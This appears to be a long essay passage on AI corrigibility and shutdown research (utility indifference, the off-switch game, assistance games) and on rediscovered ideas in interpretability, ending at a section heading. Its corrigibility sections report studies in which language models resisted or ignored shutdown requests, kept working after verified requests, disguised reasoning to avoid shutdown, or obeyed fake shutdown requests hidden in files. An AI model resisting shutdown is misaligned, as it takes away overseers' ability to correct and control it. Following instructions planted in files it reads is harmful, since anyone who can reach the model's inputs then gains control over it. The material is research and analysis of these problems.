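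Even perfect compensation gives a machine no reason to maintain its button or to build helpers that obey it. A machine that gets 100 whether or not the button is pressed won't give up one unit to repair a broken button, although Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible machines to repair their safety measures or at least report the fault. If a helper that ignores the button takes one unit less to build than a helper that obeys it, the machine builds the one that ignores it. The designs that Soares and colleagues examined failed the condition about successors, and they concluded that the problem was "wide-open". Armstrong had also warned that a machine that rewrites itself might undermine its own indifference.

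A commenter on an alignment forum later apparently rediscovered utility indifference. After reading a passage that described the shutdown problem as unsolved, the commenter thought for a few minutes and posted what looked like a solution. Another researcher suggested comparing it with Armstrong's old papers. It turned out to be utility indifference with an already known refinement, and the commenter took the post down because the work wasn't new. Armstrong's papers had circulated in the same community for years, so the commenter may have met the idea before and forgotten it, as with Wallis's page numbers.

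### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the machine an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The robot in the game tries to maximise what a human values but isn't sure what that is. If the human reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It has three choices:

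- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an overseer who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the overseer stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot defers, and would lose 4 by disabling the switch. But if the overseer makes the wrong call 45% of the time, a good action goes ahead with probability 0.6 × 0.55 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.45, so deferring is worth 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5. Acting at once is still worth 2, so the robot does better by ignoring the overseer.

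If the overseer's error rate is *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. The robot's own chance of doing harm by acting at once is also 0.4. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, a robot that favours acting will defer only to an overseer who is wrong less often than it would be. A robot that is 95% sure of its action would defer only to an overseer who errs less than 5% of the time.

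Later work has explored this weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models a human who may not always be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. Such uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the robot will leave the switch alone.

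A more basic objection is that the robot's uncertainty shrinks as it learns, so once it has learned all it can, it has little to gain from asking. Critics call this the problem of "fully updated deference", a phrase in the title of Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. This is dangerous only if the robot has confidently learned the wrong values.

Soares and colleagues had already described that danger. They imagined designers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine would study which drugs satisfy people most, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from giving people those drugs. It would be uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

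*The Off-Switch Game* was a deliberate reply to an earlier result, which it describes as showing that a robot can, at best, be indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, its lead author, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021) that building a current system as the paper proposes would not meaningfully reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because software could not yet keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty.

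### Assistance games

The off-switch game is an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share an objective that only the human knows. Two groups with very different purposes published versions of this model.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) was a six-page conference paper, and the same group published the full account in a 2014 journal article with the same title. They wanted software that could sort email, open doors in a "smart home" or predict which folder a user was looking for, and their stated motivation did not include shutdown. In their "hidden-goal" decision process, a person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook, and the assistant sees the person's actions but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the person's total reward. Fern and colleagues tested assistants in two game-like environments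 and on a real folder-navigation task, and the assistants substantially reduced the user's effort in all three.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from their behavior, to give machines human values. A robot that copied the reward of a person who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but someone who knew that a robot was learning from them would probably try to teach it. In their alternative, a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, and the human can choose actions that show the robot what that reward is.

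One of their examples shows how much this can matter. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would take this to mean that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, guess 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they are worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then concludes that the human values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 paperclips.

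The hidden-goal model can't represent this choice, because it treats the person's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. It can be used to work out the robot's best response to two paperclips, but not whether the person should have made them. The two models are otherwise similar. Both give the person and the robot a single shared objective, and both reduce to the same standard problem, in which one decision-maker can see everything except what the person wants.

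*AssistanceZero* (2025) credits both groups with introducing assistance games under different names, but it doesn't say that they worked independently. The 2016 paper is evidence against independent discovery. In it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the 2014 article, call its model a special case of their own, and explain that the main difference is how each model treats the human.

The citation shows that the team knew of the earlier work by the time they finished the 2016 paper, but not whether they knew of it when they had the idea. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that they had looked for the smallest change to a standard planning model that would add a second player who doesn't know the objective. His account and the team's concern with teaching are both consistent with an independent start, but neither rules out that somebody on the team had read Fern. *AssistanceZero* also classes some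 2013 work by Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 paper, as a small assistance game. The core model may have been discovered twice, but the 2016 paper generalises the earlier model and credits it.

Later authors have been less careful about this than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, by a former intern at the Berkeley centre where Hadfield-Menell worked, says that the 2016 paper introduced assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) credits only the 2016 paper in its introduction, and calls the problem of computing and learning good policies "unexplored". This may be true of methods that train the human's and the assistant's strategies together. But Fern and colleagues had proved in 2014 that, in a restricted version of their model, a simple short-sighted assistant performs nearly as well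 as one that knows the goal.

### Later proposals and their ancestors

Every proposal since then cites Soares and colleagues or has one of them as an author. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong published "safe interruptibility", which extends indifference to machines that make a long series of decisions. According to Hudson, the machine follows its original goal until it receives a signal, then shuts down. This works only if the machine's model of the world leaves out the machine itself and the shutdown signal.

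Holtman's paper, first released in 2019, adds a safety layer that compensates the machine when the button is pressed and that the machine has an incentive to protect. Holtman claims that this design meets all five conditions, but later described a machine that meets them all and is still less corrigible than people would like. In a small case of multiple discovery, Holtman built the factory simulator and then found a recent preprint which argued that corrigibility research needed better simulation tools. Holtman remarked that perhaps "the idea was in the air".

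In 2023 Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt set three conditions for an off switch to protect people, which Nayebi (2025) restates in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The machine must obey a shutdown command, the human must give the command whenever shutdown would be better, and shutdown itself must do no harm on average. Together these guarantee that, on average, the human doesn't lose by using the machine. Carey and Everitt built on the idea of indifference and pointed out that an indifferent machine need not maintain equipment that it uses only during shutdown.

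*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes a machine whose goal is to be shut down, a design that Soares and colleagues had treated as a failure. If such a machine escaped human control and reached its own off button, it would switch itself off, so its escape would reveal a dangerous ability. Soares and colleagues had objected that it might manipulate or threaten people into switching it off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* replies that this problem is less serious than it looks.

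Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes a machine with incomplete preferences. The indifferent machine in the earlier example valued both outcomes at exactly 100, so one extra unit on either side would make it prefer that outcome. Thornley's machine has no preference between a short run and a long one, even if one of them comes with a small bonus. It prefers one outcome to another only if both last equally long. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave like this in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose at random between long and short games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

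Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this indifference to length can be very wasteful. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers eleven, an ordinary agent collects eleven, while an agent that picks a length at random averages six. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues knew about this problem.

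Nayebi gives the machine five goals in strict order of importance: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights differ so much that no task reward can make up for failing any safety goal. Soares and colleagues had considered adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button, but rejected this because the machine would look for forms of deception that the penalty's wording missed. Nayebi's ranking stops the machine from trading honesty for task reward, but it does not fix gaps in the definition of honesty. Nayebi partly accepts this, since the proposal leaves engineers to learn accurate measures of each goal.

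Nayebi also calls this "the first implementable framework for corrigibility", and writes in the introduction that existing proposals meet the five conditions only partly. Holtman had earlier claimed to meet all five. The two claims differ in scope, because Nayebi allows for a machine that sees only part of the world and learns its goals imperfectly, but Nayebi's introduction doesn't mention Holtman.

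Hudson's "corrigibility transformation" changes what the machine gets credit for. Designers first let it refuse a shutdown request at no cost. They then reward each action as though the machine had refused, whether or not it did, and add a small bonus for accepting. The machine also considers only its immediate reward. Suppose that a robot has to reach a target, and that it can take a detour to a button which blocks shutdown requests. With made-up values and a bonus of 1, its options are:

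| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 60 | 101 |
| Take the detour, refuse shutdown | 95 | 95 |
| Take the detour, accept shutdown | 95 | 96 |

The machine's best choice is still to go straight there, but now to accept rather than refuse. As with Armstrong's compensation, the machine gets back the value it would have lost through a correction. Hudson's method worked in grid worlds, and a version written into the prompts of language models made them much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid shutdown. But the method doesn't discourage the machine from blocking requests if it loses nothing by doing so.

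### Who named corrigibility, and what it came to mean

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, released *Corrigibility* several months before the 2015 workshop to which it is usually dated. MIRI announced it in October 2014 in *New paper* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author, later recalled coining the word "corrigibility".

In a forum thread under Holtman's survey of the subject, which had credited the word "corrigibility" to Robert Miles, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought he had come up with it after some brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop, but warned that his memory was often wrong. Another commenter was 94% sure that the word came from a Facebook thread, and found it. In that thread, from May 2014, Yudkowsky had asked for help naming the concept, and Miles had suggested "Corrigible Reasoning". Yudkowsky agreed that Miles had invented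 the word, and asked people to distinguish this from inventing the concept. Holtman corrected the survey to say that Miles had named ideas already under discussion at MIRI. Like Correns, Yudkowsky had sincerely misremembered, but this time a dated record showed who had coined the word while everyone involved could still comment on it.

The same survey describes how the meaning of "corrigibility" drifted, which Holtman calls "linguistic entropy". In 2017 Paul Christiano used the word in "the broadest possible sense", for an AI that actively helps people to understand and correct it. Holtman found that none of Christiano's requirements looked like the shutdown conditions of 2015. An AI can also fit one meaning but not the other. For example, an assistant might ask excellent questions that help people work out what they want, and still refuse any change to its own goals.

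In 2020 Alex Turner proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI is corrigible if it lets people change how it behaves and doesn't manipulate them. Holtman had already given up trying to settle the word's meaning, and now uses it mainly as a keyword when discussing related work. One commenter in the thread complained that Holtman's 2019 paper called an agent corrigible after proving only a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some situations.

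Using one name for several ideas is the opposite problem to renaming. A search returns too many results, and two papers may seem to disagree when they are about different things.

Holtman also doubted how new these ideas were. Many of the stories about machines that escape control still make sense if "big business" or "big government" replaces the machine, so 5,000 years of political, legal and moral philosophy may already contain some of the answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similar connection in 2016, citing both Kerr's paper on misplaced rewards and the economics of employers and employees.

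### Is the shutdown problem hard?

Thorstad's 2026 paper questions the premise behind most of these proposals, that it is difficult to design a competent machine that will stop when people ask it to. Thorstad argues that nobody has yet shown this for the cases that matter most, in which carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. Staying on may help with one of a machine's goals, but the machine may also care about human welfare, which a catastrophe would ruin.

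Thornley had proved, under certain assumptions, that an agent will try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks, either because the request is evidence of danger or because the AI cares about people's wishes. Thorstad acknowledges that the first reason also appears in the off-switch game. The reply can therefore fail where that game does, when a machine is confident in the wrong values.

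The experimental evidence is mixed. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three leading models working through maths problems avoided an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that the study used one harmless task, that most of the problematic behaviour came from one model, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated shutdown avoidance in three leading models with clearer instructions.

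Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, have since run a broader test in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on the three sets of tasks. No model complied every time, and Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any one set, at 11.7%. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on, saying they had work to finish.

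These results show that the behaviour isn't limited to one model or one task. They don't refute Thorstad's narrower claim, because nothing terrible would have happened if the models had kept programming.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which the models could not check where a request came from. On one set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 went from complying every time to ignoring 23% of the requests. The researchers then hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. The five conditions of 2015 require a machine to shut down when someone presses the button, but they don't specify how it should tell its overseers from anyone else who can reach the button.

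## Interpretability research under two sets of names

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. Critics have complained that the field has several names for the same idea. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a series of forum posts that safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed existing work from elsewhere in machine learning. Commenters added more cases.

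Superposition is the best candidate among these alleged rediscoveries, although the safety researchers cited much of the earlier work. The other cases mostly involve new names, missing citations or loose resemblances.

### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is roughly a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a dog's ear. Interpretability would be easier if each neuron (unit) responded to one feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations instead of its own neuron.

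Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs three features. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store several features at once, the network adds up their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored numbers by the matching numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is active, the reading for A is 1, but B and C each read −0.5 although neither is there. These false readings are called interference. ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes them in this case but not in every case:

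| Active features | Stored numbers | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, two active together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out completely. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If the features are independent, two or more coincide in about 0.7% of inputs when each is active 5% of the time, and in half of all inputs when each is active half the time. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to B and C.

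In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so they interfere by +0.31, and the network needs a threshold as well as ReLU to filter out the interference.

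### Three earlier versions of the idea

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared ways for neurons to represent coloured shapes. Four shapes in four colours make 16 items. A "local" code needs 16 neurons, one for each item. A code with separate neurons for each shape and each colour needs eight, and a binary code needs only four, because 2⁴ = 16. People have called both of the smaller codes "distributed", but Elhage and colleagues' superposition corresponds only to the binary code, which has fewer neurons than there are shapes and colours.

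The binary code fails when two items appear together. If a red triangle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, the two together produce 0111, which stands for something else. Elhage and colleagues write that they treated the chance of features occurring together as a central concept, while the neuroscience they had read did not. They took the example of the shapes from Thorpe, whom they cited. A 2023 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread of Anthropic, the AI company where most of them worked, used the same examples to distinguish the two meanings of "distributed". The note claimed no novelty and included a request for references to earlier work.

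Casper's main comparison was with entanglement, a term he traced to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. A network's representation is entangled if it mixes the separate causes of variation in the data, such as an object's angle and the lighting, across its neurons. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Casper applied the idea to any layer that lacks a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts.

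Entanglement is very close to polysemanticity but broader than superposition. Two features stored along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are entangled, because each neuron responds to both. But the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons. Superposition is only one possible cause of entanglement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cites a 2024 result that polysemantic neurons can form even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. Someone who treated entanglement and superposition as synonyms could not state that result.

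The closest precedent is about words. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a word such as "tie" has only one embedding although it can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that the embedding is a weighted sum of the embeddings its separate senses would have had:

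*v*(tie) ≈ α₁*v*(tie₁) + α₂*v*(tie₂) + α₃*v*(tie₃)

"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" proves, under a simplified model of language, that the vector for a word with two senses is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would have as separate words. Each weight is that sense's share of the word's uses. If "tie" meant clothing in 300 uses and a drawn match in 100, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

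The weights and the senses are both unknown, so one word is not enough to work them out. Arora and colleagues therefore used sparse coding to look for a shared set of directions such that every word's embedding is close to a sum of just a few of them. They found about 2,000 useful directions, which they called "discourse atoms". One atom might stand for clothing and help represent "tie", "shoe" and "jacket". Embeddings usually have a few hundred dimensions, so 2,000 directions have to overlap, as A, B and C do.

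They also said that the senses lie in "linear superposition". *Toy Models of Superposition* says that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and cites both Thorpe and Bengio, but not Arora. It traces the idea in neural networks to co-author Chris Olah's earlier work on polysemantic neurons and to a 2019 paper about storing several whole models in one set of weights.

This makes an independent rediscovery plausible but doesn't prove one. The 2016 paper had been public for four years when Olah and colleagues first used "superposition" for neurons in 2020, and someone could have told them about it in conversation. The shared word is weak evidence that the idea was passed on, because physicists use it for almost anything that can be added together.

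### What the safety researchers added

Arora and colleagues studied word embeddings that were already trained, whereas Elhage and colleagues trained networks on artificial data whose true features they knew, so they could check what each network had stored and vary the conditions. Elhage and colleagues found that features switch abruptly into and out of superposition, and that a network can do simple calculations, such as taking absolute values, on features that share neurons. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated some of the main experiments from an early draft of their paper.

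Elhage and colleagues also adapted an older result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. They showed that, if a network must recover every input accurately, the number of dimensions has to grow at least in proportion to −*np* log *p*, where *n* is the number of features and *p* is the fraction of the time that each is active. In a layer of fixed size, reducing *p* from a tenth to a hundredth raises the limit on *n* about fivefold.

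Their motivation was also different. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that no feature connected with deception takes part in certain computations. They described finding the features as a fairly standard but enormous sparse coding problem. Researchers then tackled it with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations (the outputs of its units) from a few directions in a large set. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents this as a case study of a well-posed idea leading to a useful tool.

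The equation is the same as Arora's, with activations in place of word embeddings. In practice, sparse autoencoders are faster because they learn to predict the right combination for each input, while older methods usually solve a separate problem to find it. Researchers have used them to extract millions of features from large language models. Barez and colleagues credit decades of earlier work on sparse coding. They also caution that superposition is still only a hypothesis for large models, since sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

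Casper's most specific complaint about this work concerned an activation function that Anthropic published in 2022 as a remedy for polysemantic neurons. The function makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that fewer respond to each input. Casper pointed out that researchers studying entanglement had already used such competition, known as lateral inhibition, and that a famous image classifier had included a form of it in 2012. Filan objected that Anthropic's paper lists lateral inhibition among the things that might help, so Anthropic did not seem to have reinvented it.

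Casper agreed that they probably knew. He said the problem was the wider safety community, which might see the technique in isolation and overlook the alternatives. This claim is more believable than the claim of reinvention, but harder to test. When Filan asked which outside work safety researchers should know better, Casper said he probably didn't have a very good answer, though he suggested research on generating revealing inputs and the work of one MIT laboratory.

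### A probe with a new name

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a particular kind of information in a model's activations. Researchers usually train it on labelled examples. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's sense of what is true without labels. It takes a statement and its opposite, and trains a probe to give them probabilities *p* and *q* that make this penalty small:

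(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term favours probabilities that add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to both statements. Neither term requires labels for which statement is true. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 get a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 get 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Casper thought "contrastive probing" would be a clearer name. He also preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised", because the method needs matched pairs of true and false statements, and noted that other researchers had trained probes without labels by 2021. He called the points about the name nitpicks, which seems right, since the paper does use the word "probe". The method is new but belongs to a known family, and Casper did not identify an earlier one with the same penalty.

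Researchers could still lose time because of the missing references. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) took up probes from about 2016 and then discovered how misleading they could be. In badly designed experiments, many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Someone who searches only for "contrast-consistent search" could easily miss these warnings.

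### Similar problems are not repeated findings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the calculations inside a network, much as a programmer might work out the source code of a compiled program. Casper split this into proposing an explanation and testing it, and argued that the first step is an old problem under a new name. It is program synthesis when researchers start from a description of the task, program induction when they start from examples of inputs and outputs, and similar to translation between programming languages when they start from the network's weights. All three are notoriously hard, and Casper thought safety researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing networks so simple that a person could guess the program.

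One commenter thought the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinvention" or "renaming" was much too strong a term for it. Another noted that Olah and others had already written about the analogy with reverse engineering. Filan added that an interpretability researcher has all three sources of information at once, and may not need a whole program. A type checker, for example, can catch errors in code without explaining everything the code does. Casper liked this suggestion but knew of few attempts to do anything similar with a trained network.

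Casper gives a useful warning about difficulty but doesn't identify a result that safety researchers rediscovered. A closer precedent is work from the 1990s in which researchers extracted finite-state automata (simple rule-following machines) from recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues say that recent studies of circuits (the parts of a model that together produce some behaviour) "resonate" with that work.

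Casper made a similar comparison between deceptive AI and trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered only by rare inputs. In both cases, researchers have to find behaviour that ordinary testing won't reveal. A commenter replied that whether something counts as deception depends on how the system reasons, and that deception may not cause a sharp change in behaviour. Casper acknowledged that many safety researchers already knew about the connection.

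### Causal tests and causal variables

Casper was more positive about causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's 2022 method for testing explanations, but he warned against using it to test explanations made by deleting every part of a network that seems unnecessary. Other researchers had shown in 2020 that deleting connections from a random, untrained network can leave a smaller network that performs a task. The part that remains may therefore perform a task that it never performed in the full network.

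It was a commenter who suggested that causal scrubbing might duplicate research on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Both methods test an explanation by changing a network's internal values. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and somebody thinks that one unit stores the sum of the first two:

- In a causal abstraction test, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces that unit's value with the one it has for 4, 5 and 6. If the explanation is right, the answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.
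- In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes changes that should not matter. The unit's value for 2, 1 and 7 is also 3, so putting it in should leave the answer at 6.

One of the method's creators replied that they had known Geiger's work well and considered their method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite his work. They hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper. If this account is accurate, causal scrubbing is not a rediscovery, although readers could not have known that from the original post.

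Both tests copy values from one run of a network into another, a technique many researchers call activation patching. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two groups, including Geiger's, first applied it to neural networks in 2020, but a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper.

The other case from the comments was finite factored sets, a theory by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. Judea Pearl, in his well-known theory of causation, starts with a list of variables and asks which ones affect which. Garrabrant starts with a set of possible outcomes and asks how to divide it into variables. Two coin tosses, for example, have four possible outcomes. The variables could be the result of each coin, or the result of the first coin and whether the two match. Either pair identifies the outcome.

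A commenter noted that academics in causal representation learning were also asking where the variables come from. Posts about finite factored sets didn't mention this field, and the commenter thought people who hadn't read its work were unlikely to improve on it. A defender answered that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and was deliberately extending it, and that the academic survey in question described the problem without solving it.

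The defender made clear that Garrabrant's work is an acknowledged extension of Pearl's, but didn't say whether Garrabrant knew about causal representation learning. The commenter accepted that the two approaches were distinct, so the two groups may have asked the same question without making the same discovery.

### The defence of reframing

Some commenters thought Casper was wrong to treat repetition as a fault. One argued that people don't see everything that follows from what they know, so restating a familiar idea in new terms can lead them to conclusions they would otherwise have missed. Rediscovering an idea also teaches a person how to make such discoveries, which reading about it does not.

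Another commenter thought it was normal for two groups to use different words for the same topic, since each name may highlight a different aspect of it and most researchers can remember that others use another name. The commenter also suspected that almost any paper looks unoriginal to a critic who searches the literature with hindsight, and wanted to see an older paper on entanglement that had made the same points with similar experiments.

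Casper accepted that reframing can be productive. He gave Filan the example of Turing machines and the lambda calculus, two definitions of computation from the 1930s that turned out to be equivalent. He doubted that superposition was such a case and thought its separate vocabulary had isolated a generation of researchers from useful work.

The example of computation suggests when each side is right. Two descriptions are worth more than one if people know how to translate between them, because they can then use results from one in the other. Otherwise, two groups are just doing some of the same work. Alan Turing proved the two descriptions of computation equivalent within about a year. Elhage and colleagues gained something similar when they connected superposition to compressed sensing, as did the researchers who recognised linear attention as a form of fast weights.

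### How two communities formed

NLP researchers had the strongest reason to complain, because they began publishing studies of how neural networks represent grammar around 2016. In 2018 they started a workshop called BlackboxNLP, which soon became one of the most popular in their field. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image classifiers from the usual method of interpreting them, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a decision.

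According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from NLP, Olah's approach was new in the study of images. But in 2021 his group switched to language models, where others had been examining neurons, attention and probes for years. Many newcomers followed from outside NLP or outside machine learning, often because they worried that AI could threaten human survival.

For some time the two groups had little contact. Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often started with work from 2021 or 2022. Many NLP researchers did not know the newcomers' community existed.

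The arguments started when the newcomers began submitting papers to academic conferences. In 2023 one NLP researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Another, Yonatan Belinkov, complained that a new paper did not engage with about five years of earlier research.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that by then people were using "mechanistic" to describe four things: research that identifies causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, any work by the newer community, and interpretability research in general. NLP researchers were also adopting the label, partly because it attracted students and funding.

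### Signs of a merger

Since 2025 the two groups have begun to work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations, along with established academics. Its authors include Casper and also Geiger, whose work the causal scrubbing post had failed to cite. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has Saphra among its authors and Bengio among its senior advisers. Barez and colleagues write that scattered communities have "increasingly converged" under the term "mechanistic interpretability", and they trace the field's history back well before the term existed.

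The NLP workshop has also adopted some of the newer field's methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, cites Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper and other work from BlackboxNLP. The workshop then used the benchmark for a public competition, which Belinkov, who had complained in 2023, helped to run. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which some entrants tried to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and others tried to find where it stores a particular variable.

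These projects involve some of the best-known people on each side, so they may overstate how much everyone else has changed. Checking this would require a count of citations between the two groups. The nearest available figures are for whole fields. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that between 2015 and 2024, papers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision each cited their own field more than twice as often as chance would predict.

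The safety researchers' vocabulary has spread. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general work on the theory of deep learning, explains superposition as a standard concept. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) lists a 2025 paper that relates superposition to sparse coding and to the theory of when hidden factors can be recovered from data, so at least some authors now connect the two literatures.

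The term "mechanistic" is less settled. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that academics have not broadly adopted it, which is hard to reconcile with its use at the main NLP interpretability workshop that year. Researchers who use the term disagree about what it covers. Sharkey and colleagues reserve it for work on the mechanisms that let a network generalise, while Barez and colleagues include any study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and refers readers to Geiger.

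## How often the same discovery is made twice

Case histories can't show how often discoveries are repeated, so researchers have tried to measure this by listing multiple discoveries, fitting statistical models to the lists, surveying scientists and searching databases. The better counts in academic science suggest that 2% to 3% of projects duplicate another project at about the same time. The rate is probably much higher for the most sought-after discoveries, and it is about a hundred times lower in one count of patents. None of these counts covers machine learning.

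### Lists of multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Merton later assembled 264. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, credit the largest list to the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who they say found 1,434 such cases in a decade of manual searching. That number is hard to trace, because Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, gives 579 for a study published in 1979. Li and colleagues also date the cases from 1350 to 1990, but the two papers they cite for the total appeared in 1978 and 1983, before that period ended.

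Even an accurate list can't give a rate without the total number of discoveries. Merton's 264 multiples would be 26% of the total if scientists made 1,000 comparable discoveries in the period he covered, but only about 0.26% if they made 100,000. People who compile such lists also look mainly at famous discoveries, which may well attract more rivals than ordinary work does.

### The Poisson model

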